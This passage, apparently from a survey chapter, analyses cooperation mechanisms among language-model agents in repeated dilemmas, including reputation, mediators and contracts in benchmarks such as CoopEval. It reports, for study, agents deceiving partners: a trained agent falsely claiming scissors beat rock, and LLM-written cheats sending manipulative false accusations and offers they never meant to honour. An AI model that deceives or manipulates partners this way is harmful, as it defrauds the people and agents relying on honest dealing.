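So far each agent has seen its partner's actions perfectly. In practice, the travel agent might mistake a careful but wrong forecast for careless work. Suppose each agent misreads its partner's action 1 percent of the time, so one of them makes a mistake about every 50 rounds. The table shows what happens if both agents follow the same strategy over a very long interaction.

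| Strategy of both agents | After one misreading | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | Both defect for good | 1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting until the next misreading | 1.50 |
| Tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten | They take turns defecting for a while, then recover | 1.92 |
| Tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in three | They recover after two defections on average | 1.98 |

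Tit-for-tat deters defection at the same δ as permanent retaliation. A defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, when its partner copies the defection. But the two agents then take turns defecting, because each keeps copying the other's last move. After enough misreadings, all four outcomes of the game are equally common, so the average payoff is 1.5.

Copying a defection also costs the victim money. At δ = 0.8, a victim that retaliates gets 3 now, 0 next, then 3 again, and so on, for an expected total of 8.3. If it ignores the defection, both agents return to cooperation and it expects 10. A self-interested victim would therefore forgive, so tit-for-tat, unlike permanent retaliation, relies partly on an empty threat.

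Forgiveness reduces the damage from mistakes but also weakens the penalty for defecting. If an agent forgives a share f of defections, a defector loses only 2(1 − f) on average in the next round. Deterrence then requires 2δ(1 − f) to be at least 1. At δ = 0.8, the agent can forgive up to 37.5 percent of defections, though misreadings lower this limit slightly. The version that Affonso used as a scripted opponent forgives one in ten, well below the limit. Permanent retaliation is less of a problem in short interactions, because the agents often finish before anyone makes a mistake.

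### How language models play repeated dilemmas

Early experiments with language models seldom ran for more than ten rounds. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and repeated each game 100 times. Each model's partner cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The model saw the last ten rounds and had to maximise its points in the long run.

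Llama 2 mostly defected on partners that cooperated less than 40 percent of the time, and switched to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 70 percent. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds unless its partner always cooperated. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually and sometimes defected even on a partner that always cooperated. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models were at least as cooperative as typical human players. But the partners ignored what the models did, so defecting in every round would have earned the most. The experiment shows how these now very old models treated friendly and hostile partners, not whether they understood that cooperation can be profitable. GPT-4 was much less forgiving. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it defected for good after a single defection, even if its partner went back to cooperating.

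In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) worked out the models' strategies directly. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times what it would do after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The options had neutral labels and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation again makes defection unprofitable only if δ is at least one half. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and only Gemini ever defected in the first round. The models differed in how they responded to a defection.

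| Model | Strategy | Equilibrium if the game has a 1% chance of ending each round? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Defects only after its partner has exploited it | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Keeps defecting after exploiting a partner; cooperates 42% of the time after mutual defection | No |
| GPT-4o | Cooperates only after mutual cooperation, which amounts to permanent retaliation | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Cooperates 54% of the time after exploiting a partner | No |
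| Llama 3.3 70B | Forgives 26% of the defections it suffers | Yes |

Claude's strategy, known as Forgiver, looks reasonable but fails to deter a partner from always defecting. Such a partner gets 5 in the first round. Claude defects in the second, so the partner gets 1. Claude then cooperates again because the last round was mutual defection, and the partner gets another 5. As this cycle repeats, the partner averages 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. Since the 5 comes first, the partner ends up ahead if there is any chance that the game will stop. Forgiver nonetheless won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues ran between the five models' strategies, because the other strategies mostly cooperated too.

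The researchers also told the models the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1 to 50 percent. Theory and experiments with people both suggest that agents should cooperate less as this chance rises. Gemini and GPT-5 did, but Claude and Llama didn't change. Llama had switched to permanent retaliation in these tests, which is an equilibrium even at 50 percent, so it didn't need to adapt. Claude kept using Forgiver, which was not an equilibrium at any of the values.

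In ten-round games with a known end, four of the five models cooperated throughout. The fifth, GPT-5, cooperated until the last round of every game and then defected, so none of the five followed the backward argument beyond its first step. Newer models varied in the same way in Affonso's ten-round games. An agent that cooperates to the end earns less than it could, but two such agents earn more than two that follow the backward argument all the way to the first round.

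A single sentence in the prompt could override all this. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. Defecting that often is a poor way to maximise points against a partner that retaliates, but owners will probably give their agents instructions similar to that sentence. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), newer models also responded to instructions when they wrote strategies under aggressive, cooperative or neutral prompts. Pairs of neutral strategies cooperated at least 88 percent of the time, while pairs of aggressive ones cooperated about 0 percent of the time for Claude 4.6, 1 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini and 41 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

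Language models seem able to play these games well. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered them in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models matched or beat the best of these strategies, and detected within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy.

### Longer memories can reduce cooperation

Permanent retaliation needs a record of the past, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer record often reduces cooperation. They tested seven open-weight models on the four dilemmas in *CoopEval*. Two or three copies of a model played together for up to 500 rounds, knowing that each round had a 99 percent chance of leading to another. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

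Without history, the agents mostly defected in the public goods and trust games. Seeing two past rounds raised cooperation sharply in most cases. As the history grew longer, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95 percent or more in the other ten.

| | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
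| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 88.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 99.8% | 100% |

The prisoner's dilemma was the easiest of the four games. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round, regardless of how much history they saw. Testing only that game would have missed most of the problem.

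Liu and colleagues' explanation for the decline is similar to the misreading example. A stray defection provokes retaliation, and a long history keeps both visible for many rounds. To check that the content of the record was responsible rather than its length, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. When they paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80, the agent with the longer memory defected more.

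Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the game where it did so most, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly, but in only 6.9 percent of rounds when it reasoned first. The effect depended on the kind of reasoning, however. After the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, its cooperation with 80 rounds visible rose to at least 95 percent in all four games, from 85 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and 17 to 50 percent in the others.

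That result is less conclusive than it looks. Because 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It also played against copies of itself, so the test couldn't show whether the training had made it easier to exploit. For a platform, the easier remedy is to show agents only a short history, which works as a crude form of forgiveness.

### Training an agent that it doesn't pay to exploit

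An owner may want an agent that cooperates with partners that cooperate and stops when they don't. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues first show that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't produce such an agent. They trained models from several families to maximise their own reward in three ten-round games, and every model became greedy in all three.

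The first game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, two agents repeatedly divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 to an agent. Both agents say how many of each item they want, and if the demands exceed the supply, the game splits the items in proportion to the demands. The third game, Trust-and-Split, uses only coins, and each agent holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages before making their demands, so they can lie about their hands, but they see each other's hands and demands afterwards. Together they earn the most if both tell the truth and the agent with the winning hand gets all the coins.

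Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better the agent did from that point on than in comparable games. The researchers used a method called Advantage Alignment, which adds a second term. The weight on agent 1's action in round t becomes

A₁(t) + β × γ × A₂(t) × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) × A₁(k)]

where A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, β sets the strength of the new term, and γ gives recent rounds more weight. If agent 1 has done well recently, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help agent 2. If agent 1 has done badly, the sum is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt agent 2. The agent therefore learns to return good and bad treatment, although nobody has told it to play tit-for-tat.

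The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for versions of the model Qwen-2.5-7B, with eight training runs each.

| Training | With its own copy | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both agents' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The prosocial agents, which are trained on the sum of rewards, do best among themselves. But a greedy agent gets 50.6 when it plays against them, slightly more than they get from each other, so it has no incentive to change. A greedy agent gets only 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent, while a second Advantage Alignment agent gets 41.6.

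A harder test is whether a new agent can learn to exploit a fixed one. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, it began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a single run, the new agent also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because no other strategy scored higher.

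Owners have a selfish reason to use such an agent, but not to use a purely prosocial one. But the method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. The trained agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to their 37.1. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which a developer has in a simulation but not in a market. The finished agent doesn't need them.

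### Reputation among changing partners

In a large market, the travel agent may never meet the same data agent again, so it can't retaliate itself. The data agent's later partners can retaliate instead if they can see what it has done. The arithmetic stays the same, except that δ is now the chance that the data agent will trade again with anyone.

Not every later partner will check the record. Suppose a share v of them check it and defect against anyone who has ever defected, while the rest cooperate with everyone. An agent with a bad record then does best to keep defecting, and earns 3 − 2v per round on average. Cooperation is at least as good as defection when v × δ is at least one half. At δ = 0.8, this requires at least 62.5 percent of later partners to check the record and act on it.

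The simplest record lists an agent's past actions but not whom they affected, so punishing a defector looks like any other defection. Suppose the travel agent meets a data agent with a bad record and expects it to defect. If the travel agent also defects, it gets 1 now, but later partners see the defection on its record and defect on it, so at δ = 0.8 it expects 1 + 4 = 5 in total. If it cooperates, it gets 0 now but keeps a clean record, and expects 0 + 8 = 8. The travel agent is therefore better off letting the data agent exploit it. If other agents reason the same way, nobody punishes defectors, and the threat of punishment does not deter defection.

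A richer record also shows whom each agent defected on and what that partner had done before. Later partners can then treat the travel agent's defection as justified, so punishing yields 1 + 8 = 9, more than the 8 from cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues prove that such records can support cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is high enough. With simple records, they obtain only a Nash equilibrium, which can rely on threats that agents would not carry out.

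Richer records are harder to use, because every later partner has to judge old disputes between strangers correctly. People seem to rely mostly on simple records. The language models in *CoopEval* cooperated slightly more with simple records than with rich ones, though less than in repeated dealings with one partner. Both kinds of record also become unreliable if agents can file false reports or return under a new name.

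### Letting agents cut ties

Agents can keep punishment from being mistaken for defection if they are free to refuse a partner. In the running example, an agent that doesn't trade keeps its 1 unit, as it would under mutual defection. Refusing therefore punishes a known defector as much as defecting would, and leaves no defection on the punisher's record.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet, a system that gives agents this choice. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, scores it from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep the connection. It can also pass its opinion on to other agents, which judge how credible the gossip is and may cut ties because of it. The agents handle all this through prompts, with no fixed formula for reputation.

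The experiments used 20 copies of GPT-4o mini, some prompted to be self-interested and others to care about the group. The prisoner's dilemma used ten of each. In a second scenario, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and in a third, they invested money with a partner that could break its promise to share the returns. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

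| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| With gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The smallest of the three rises, from 0.19 to 0.85, was in the energy-saving programme. Without the system, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 0.09, even though half the agents' prompts described them as altruistic. The system also raised cooperation in that game with two other models, from 0.10 to 0.95 with Qwen3 plus and from 0.25 to 0.95 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

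Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90 percent of it in the energy-saving scenario was positive and so gave few warnings about defectors. The effect of cutting ties is harder to determine because Ren and colleagues didn't test agents that had reputations but couldn't leave a partner. High-reputation agents formed dense clusters and isolated the defectors, and an isolated defector has fewer chances to defect. Some of the increase in cooperation may therefore have come from defectors interacting less rather than behaving differently.

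## Comparing the mechanisms with language-model agents

Most of the experiments so far tested one mechanism each, on different models and games, so they can't show which mechanism works best. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al.), the benchmark that supplied the running example, was the first study to keep the models and games fixed and change only the mechanism. It compared repeated dealings, reputation, mediators and contracts.

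### One test for four mechanisms

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 set to reason briefly, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B. They played every possible match-up of the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels, so no model could identify the cooperative action from its label.

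In the repeated games, the same agents kept meeting, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one, while in the reputation games partners changed every round. Agents in both saw up to three past rounds. The researchers tested both the simple and the rich records described earlier.

The agents had to write the rules for mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a design and then voted for every proposal it approved of. The design with the most approvals won, and a random draw settled ties. A mediator design specified which action the mediator would play for the agents that delegated to it, depending on how many did. A contract design assigned a number of points to each action. An agent received those points from the other agents if the number was positive and gave points to them if it was negative. The contract took effect only if every agent then signed it, after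 which the transfers were binding. In the running example, a contract that awards 2 points for cooperating and none for defecting would make cooperation dominant, much as the transfer of 1.5 did.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. Their theorem extends the result for repeated dealings and rich records to mediators and contracts. Agents can reach any outcome they all strictly prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. They can do so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though they must first propose designs and vote on them. In this equilibrium, everyone proposes the same good design, approves only that design, and defects if another one wins. An agent that expects this from the others gains nothing by deviating.

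The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, since everyone can still reject every contract and defect. It also assumes that agents remember the whole history. For agents that see only a few rounds, as in the experiment, Tewolde and colleagues prove the weaker result that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. The experiment's settings met the conditions for this result in all four games, though only by a small margin in the trust game. In that game, a partner that keeps the proceeds gains 10 and then loses 6 in each of at least three rounds. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, the expected loss is at least 6 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) = 11.7.

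### What the agents earned

Tewolde and colleagues compare games with different stakes by normalising payoffs to 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. For example, an average of 1.84 points in the prisoner's dilemma becomes 0.84. The last column below shows their overall result, and the others show their averages for each game, converted here to the same scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
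|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repeated dealings | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, rich record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts came first overall, but nearly all of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game, the only one with three players. In the other three games, the two mechanisms were within 0.05 of each other. Repeated dealings did better than both in the trust game. Each match-up was run only three times, so small gaps within a single game are weak evidence of a real difference. A designer dealing with only two agents at a time therefore has no strong reason, based on these results, to prefer contracts to a mediator.

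The averages also don't show how much the gains differed between models. Contracts move points between agents, so one agent can earn more than it would if everyone cooperated. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, while Claude averaged 0.56. Claude's shortfall came entirely from the public goods game, where it earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each agent gets when nobody contributes. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, but its score in that game varied so much across the three runs that a single bad run could explain the shortfall.

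### Why some mechanisms were harder to use

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and act on it. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. An agent that relies on reputation has to predict what a partner will do next from the partner's history.

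The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58 percent of their reasoning, far more than under any other mechanism. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, as they should in theory. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so an agent had less to gain from building a good record than the theory assumes.

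The evidence that rich records work worse than simple ones is weaker. Tewolde and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma with different history lengths and continuation probabilities, and the rich record did better than the simple one in two of the five settings. With both kinds of record, agents earned most when the history was shortest. Tewolde and colleagues point to Liu and colleagues, who found that longer histories often reduce cooperation. With both kinds of record, agents also earned most when the continuation probability was lowest. Theory predicts the opposite, because an agent that is less likely to play again has less reason to protect its reputation.

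The voting stage helped weaker models, because a group needs only one competent designer. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. When a contract won, the agents nearly always signed it. Mediators were harder for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate even after a good design had won. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was dominant but still chose at random to remain unpredictable. Tewolde and colleagues attribute the overall gap between contracts and mediators to these two models.

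Contracts had their own weakness in the trust game, where the two players have different roles. Claude's proposed contracts made cooperation stable 83 percent of the time, but those from other models did so only half to two thirds of the time.

Tewolde warns that the benchmark includes only one or two versions of each mechanism, so other versions could produce a different ranking. The voting stage may have given mediators and contracts an advantage, since it let agents agree on common rules before they played. In the reputation games, agents had no chance to agree beforehand on which past defections were justified.

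### When better-earning models spread

The averages in the table assume that all six models are equally common. In a real market, owners would probably switch to the models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. At each step, every model's share of the population changes in proportion to

old share × e^(0.1 × payoff),

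where the payoff is what the model earns on average against the current population. The shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. The simulation starts with equal shares and runs for 1,000 steps.

In the running example without a mechanism, a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator. Each step therefore multiplies the ratio of cooperators to defectors by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. If half the population cooperates at the start, less than 1 percent does after 50 steps, and the average payoff falls from 1.5 to nearly 1. Under a contract that makes a defector pay 1.5 to a cooperator, a cooperator always earns 0.5 more than a defector, so under the same process the share of defectors shrinks toward zero.

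The six models followed this pattern.

| | Payoff with equal shares | Payoff after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repeated dealings | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated regularly. It earned −0.13, less than it would have if everyone had defected, so its share shrank and the other models lost the partner they had been exploiting. With a mechanism, the models whose shares shrank were mainly those that used it badly, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Contracts and mediators ended up level because the models that had failed to delegate had become rare. Tewolde and colleagues give no such figures for reputation, because an agent's payoff there depends on a changing series of partners and can't be reduced to match-ups between models.

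The result for repeated dealings depends more on the starting population than the table suggests. Suppose some agents retaliate permanently after a defection, the rest always defect, and the continuation probability is 0.8. Two retaliators expect 10 each over the whole interaction, and two defectors expect 5 each. When a retaliator meets a defector, the retaliator expects 4 and the defector expects 7. Retaliators earn more on average than defectors only if they make up over a quarter of the population, and below that share selection favours the defectors. The benchmark started with many models that cooperate conditionally, which a new market might lack.

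Replicator dynamics also can't introduce a new strategy, because it only changes how common the six existing models are. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a newly trained agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. The payoffs near 1 show that cooperation was the most profitable strategy among these six models, but Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work whether the mechanisms would hold up against an agent trained to defeat them.

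### Newer models and more realistic stories

All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and are now well behind the frontier. But the study of similarity scores by Kundu and colleagues tested mostly newer models, and nearly all of them also defected in the prisoner's dilemma when they received no score. Newer models therefore still need mechanisms, at least when they are instructed to maximise points. The study did not test mediators or contracts on these models, so the ranking still comes from tests on the older ones.

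Kundu and colleagues compared their results with the benchmark's. When they calculated similarity from moral or personality tests, agents achieved about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, which the researchers rank second, just above mediators. However, their figure comes from the prisoner's dilemma alone, whereas the 0.695 for mediators is an average that includes harder games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mediators reached 0.83 and repeated dealings 0.77, so the calculated similarity scores would rank fourth. When the models judged their own similarity, results ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 depending on the test and on what the models could see, and even the best result would rank third.

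How much a mechanism can add depends on how agents behave without it, and their behaviour changes with the wording of the game. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of a simple game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The table shows how often four models chose the cooperative action in the scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma.

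| | Cooperative choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% |

The same models, apart from GPT-4o, defected almost every time in *CoopEval*. A story about weapons or medical malpractice gives a model reasons to cooperate that are missing from a table of points. Cobben and colleagues also tested five interventions, which improved outcomes by up to 31 percent. Mediation worked best, whereas in *CoopEval* it came second to contracts. Mechanisms have less room to improve outcomes when agents already cooperate. For commercial agents, the point-maximising version is probably the better guide, since owners will usually tell their agents to get the best deal.

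### A marketplace with a growing number of cheats

The benchmark's games are short and abstract, and none of its agents is trying to wreck the system. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mechanisms in a simulated market that included deliberate cheats. The market had 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each could produce one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that consumed it, so a one-for-one swap earned each side 2. An agent could also take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. Goods spoiled at 20 percent a round, which discouraged hoarding.

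Each agent traded with seven to nine neighbours and could send private and public messages. Ng and Shen prompted each agent to care only about its own utility. After round 50, they added four cheats programmed never to deliver. They added four more after round 100 and eight after round 150, for a total of 16 cheats among 34 agents. They ran this 200-round market eight times, once with communication only and once with each of seven mechanisms. The table gives the average utility of the 18 original agents.

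| | What agents or the platform could do | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Delegate a trade to a neutral party | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | Drop neighbours and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Governance | Warn, fine and suspend offenders automatically | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Communication only | Send messages | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
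| Contracts | Sign deals with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Public reputation | See a trust score for every agent | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Court | Pay 1 to file a complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | Pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Under mediation, much as in the earlier examples, the agents voted on the mediator's rules at the start and then chose for each trade whether to delegate. If both sides delegated, the mediator carried out the swap and neither could cheat. Agents paid no fee and used the mediator for 57.8 percent of trades. Mediation's lead over communication alone grew in every stage, from 41 units in the first 50 rounds to 124 in the last 50. We would expect this growth if mediation protected agents from cheats, and it is better evidence of that protection than the totals alone.

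However, Ng and Shen tested only one model, and they ran each condition only once, so nobody knows how much the totals would vary between runs. Besides a description of the mediator, the mediation prompt included a statement that delegation was the agents' strongest tool against defection and advice to use it with partners that had cheated before. Part of mediation's lead may come from that advice.

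Mediation also produced higher utility with fewer trades than the market with communication only, 8,330 against 12,563. Ng and Shen's own figures therefore don't support their argument that a higher volume of trade goes with higher utility. Dividing the original agents' combined utility by the number of trades gives about 3.4 units per trade with mediation and 1.7 without. Mediated trades may have been larger, or agents may have wasted fewer goods on partners that didn't deliver, but the totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

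It is also unclear how much the original agents would have cheated without the mediator. In the mediation run, none of the direct trades between these agents ended in defection. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of using the mediator deterred cheating. A simpler explanation is that the agents had little reason to cheat. An agent that withholds a unit saves at most the 1 unit of utility it would use to make a replacement, but it risks losing a partner that remembers every past defection and could have earned it 2 in each future swap. The communication-only market therefore already included repeated dealings, the mechanism that reached 0.587 in *CoopEval*.

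The poor results for peer sanctions and the court are harder to explain. Ng and Shen argue that agents left others to pay for punishment and that the filing fee discouraged complaints. But if agents had just ignored these options, they should have earned about as much as with communication only, and they earned 35 to 41 percent less in the first 50 rounds, before any cheat had arrived. Either the agents used the options in harmful ways or the threat of punishment discouraged them from trading. Bin Tareaf and Teo also found that adding an option to punish can reduce cooperation among language models.

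### An attack that the market survived

Ng and Shen then tried to break the winning mechanism. They replaced the simple cheats with cheats whose messages a language model wrote, and rewrote the model's instructions six times to strengthen the attack. Compared with the simple cheats, the six versions changed the original agents' utility by +14.0, −4.3, −6.7, −2.4, −2.4 and −13.3 percent.

In the last and most harmful version, the cheats sent 1,099 private messages that each mentioned a real trade and added an uncheckable accusation about motive, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also made 766 attractive offers that they never meant to honour. The original agents made 1,367 trades among themselves in rounds 51 to 100, compared with 1,912 when they faced the simple cheats. Their utility stayed positive throughout, and it usually recovered within 10 to 20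 rounds after new cheats arrived. Ng and Shen conclude that cheats can weaken mediation but not defeat it.

The first version of the attack raised utility by 14 percent, slightly more than the final version lowered it, which casts doubt on the size of these effects. Ng and Shen think the clumsy saboteurs gave the other agents more chances to trade. If the increase was instead due to chance, the 13.3 percent loss could be too, especially since it is the largest loss in six attempts. The drop in trade among the original agents does suggest that the messages did some damage. Mediation's 29 percent lead over communication only is about twice as large as either change, so it is less likely to be noise, but its 15 percent lead over network rewiring could be noise.

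Comparing the first 50 rounds of the mediation runs would give a better estimate of the noise, because no cheat had entered by then and the conditions were identical.

The test also provides little evidence on whether mediation resists attack better than other mechanisms do. Ng and Shen define a mechanism as robust if it keeps utility positive under attack, both in absolute terms and relative to a market without the mechanism under the same attack. They ran the attacks only on mediation, so they checked only the first half of their definition. The attackers also couldn't tamper with the mediator. They were instructed to vote for rules that removed its protections, but the agents had chosen the mediator's rules at the start, 50 rounds before the first attacker arrived. And because the mediator was part of the simulation's code, nobody could bribe it as members bribed the leaders in Baltaji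 and Varshney's experiment.

### Why contracts came first in one study and fifth in the other

Contracts had the highest average payoff in *CoopEval* but finished slightly below communication alone in the marketplace. Much of this difference comes from how the two studies set up their contracts.

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Ng and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | All players, on one contract that wins a vote | Two traders, separately for each deal |
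| Enforcement | Automatic transfers that nobody can avoid | A penalty of 6 after a breach |
| Alternative to a contract | A single game in which nearly everyone defects | Repeated trade with partners whose record agents remember |
| Payoff with contracts | 0.801 | 1130 |
| Payoff without contracts | 0.072 | 1209 |

In the marketplace, an agent had to propose terms, wait for a signature and then rely on its partner to deliver. Agents created 4,817 contracts, but partners rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 that came due, 708 (21.3 percent) ended in a breach. Agents that would have delivered anyway had little to gain from this process. A contract can add much more when nearly all agents would otherwise defect than when most already deliver.

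The breaches are puzzling, because a penalty of 6 is far more than an agent saves by withholding one unit. Cheats may have signed some of these contracts, and other agents may have promised goods they then didn't have. A fixed penalty also becomes a weaker deterrent as deals grow. A penalty of 6 deters an agent that would save 1 by not delivering, but not one that would save 7. In *CoopEval*, an agent could still defect after signing, but it couldn't avoid the payment.

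Ng and Shen overstate the result when they say that contracting collapsed. The market with contracts had only 22 percent as many trades as the market with communication only, but it produced 93 percent as much utility. As cheats arrived, utility rose from 271 in the first 50 rounds to 287 in the last 50 with contracts, while it fell from 318 to 283 with communication only. Each market was run only once, so this is only a hint that contracts offered some protection against cheats, though the process took a lot of time and resources.

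Other work also points to enforcement as the main difference. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (August 2026) had agents negotiate contracts in ordinary language and then carry them out. It reports that the agents broke their contracts when it suited them. Forbidding breaches in the prompt, or adding incentives from repeated dealings, made breaches less common but often reduced what the agents gained from the contracts.

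*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts that agents negotiate but do not enforce themselves. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares and pay for each step with a chip of the same colour. Each starts with chips that mostly match only half the squares, so they often need each other's help. In one version, an agent can promise to pay for its partner's later moves and then refuse, so whoever helps first takes a risk. Agents can negotiate a contract before they move. In one type of contract, a program hands over the promised chip as soon as the partner reaches the agreed square, and an agent that has run out of chips scores zero for the whole game. In another, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and a separate model reads the negotiation at every turn to decide whether it covers the next move.

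Wyse and colleagues found that contracts of this kind can produce better joint results than ordinary trading. Their agents bargained in pairs, as in the marketplace, so bargaining in pairs doesn't by itself make contracts fail. But they negotiated once per game rather than once per trade, and an agent that had agreed to hand over a chip couldn't later keep it. A marketplace could copy both features by having agents agree on standard terms when they join and by holding the promised goods or money until both sides deliver.

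## What contracts cannot specify

Holding goods until both sides deliver protects a trader only if somebody can check what arrived. A platform can count units of a good, but it can't easily tell how much care went into a piece of software. Suppose two firms' agents build a product together, and each can work hard, do the minimum or walk away. Working hard lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. Doing the minimum lowers its own by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Walking away changes neither payoff. The table gives the row agent's payoff.

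| | Partner works hard | Partner does the minimum | Partner walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Works hard** | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Does the minimum** | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| **Walks away** | 4 | 2 | 0 |

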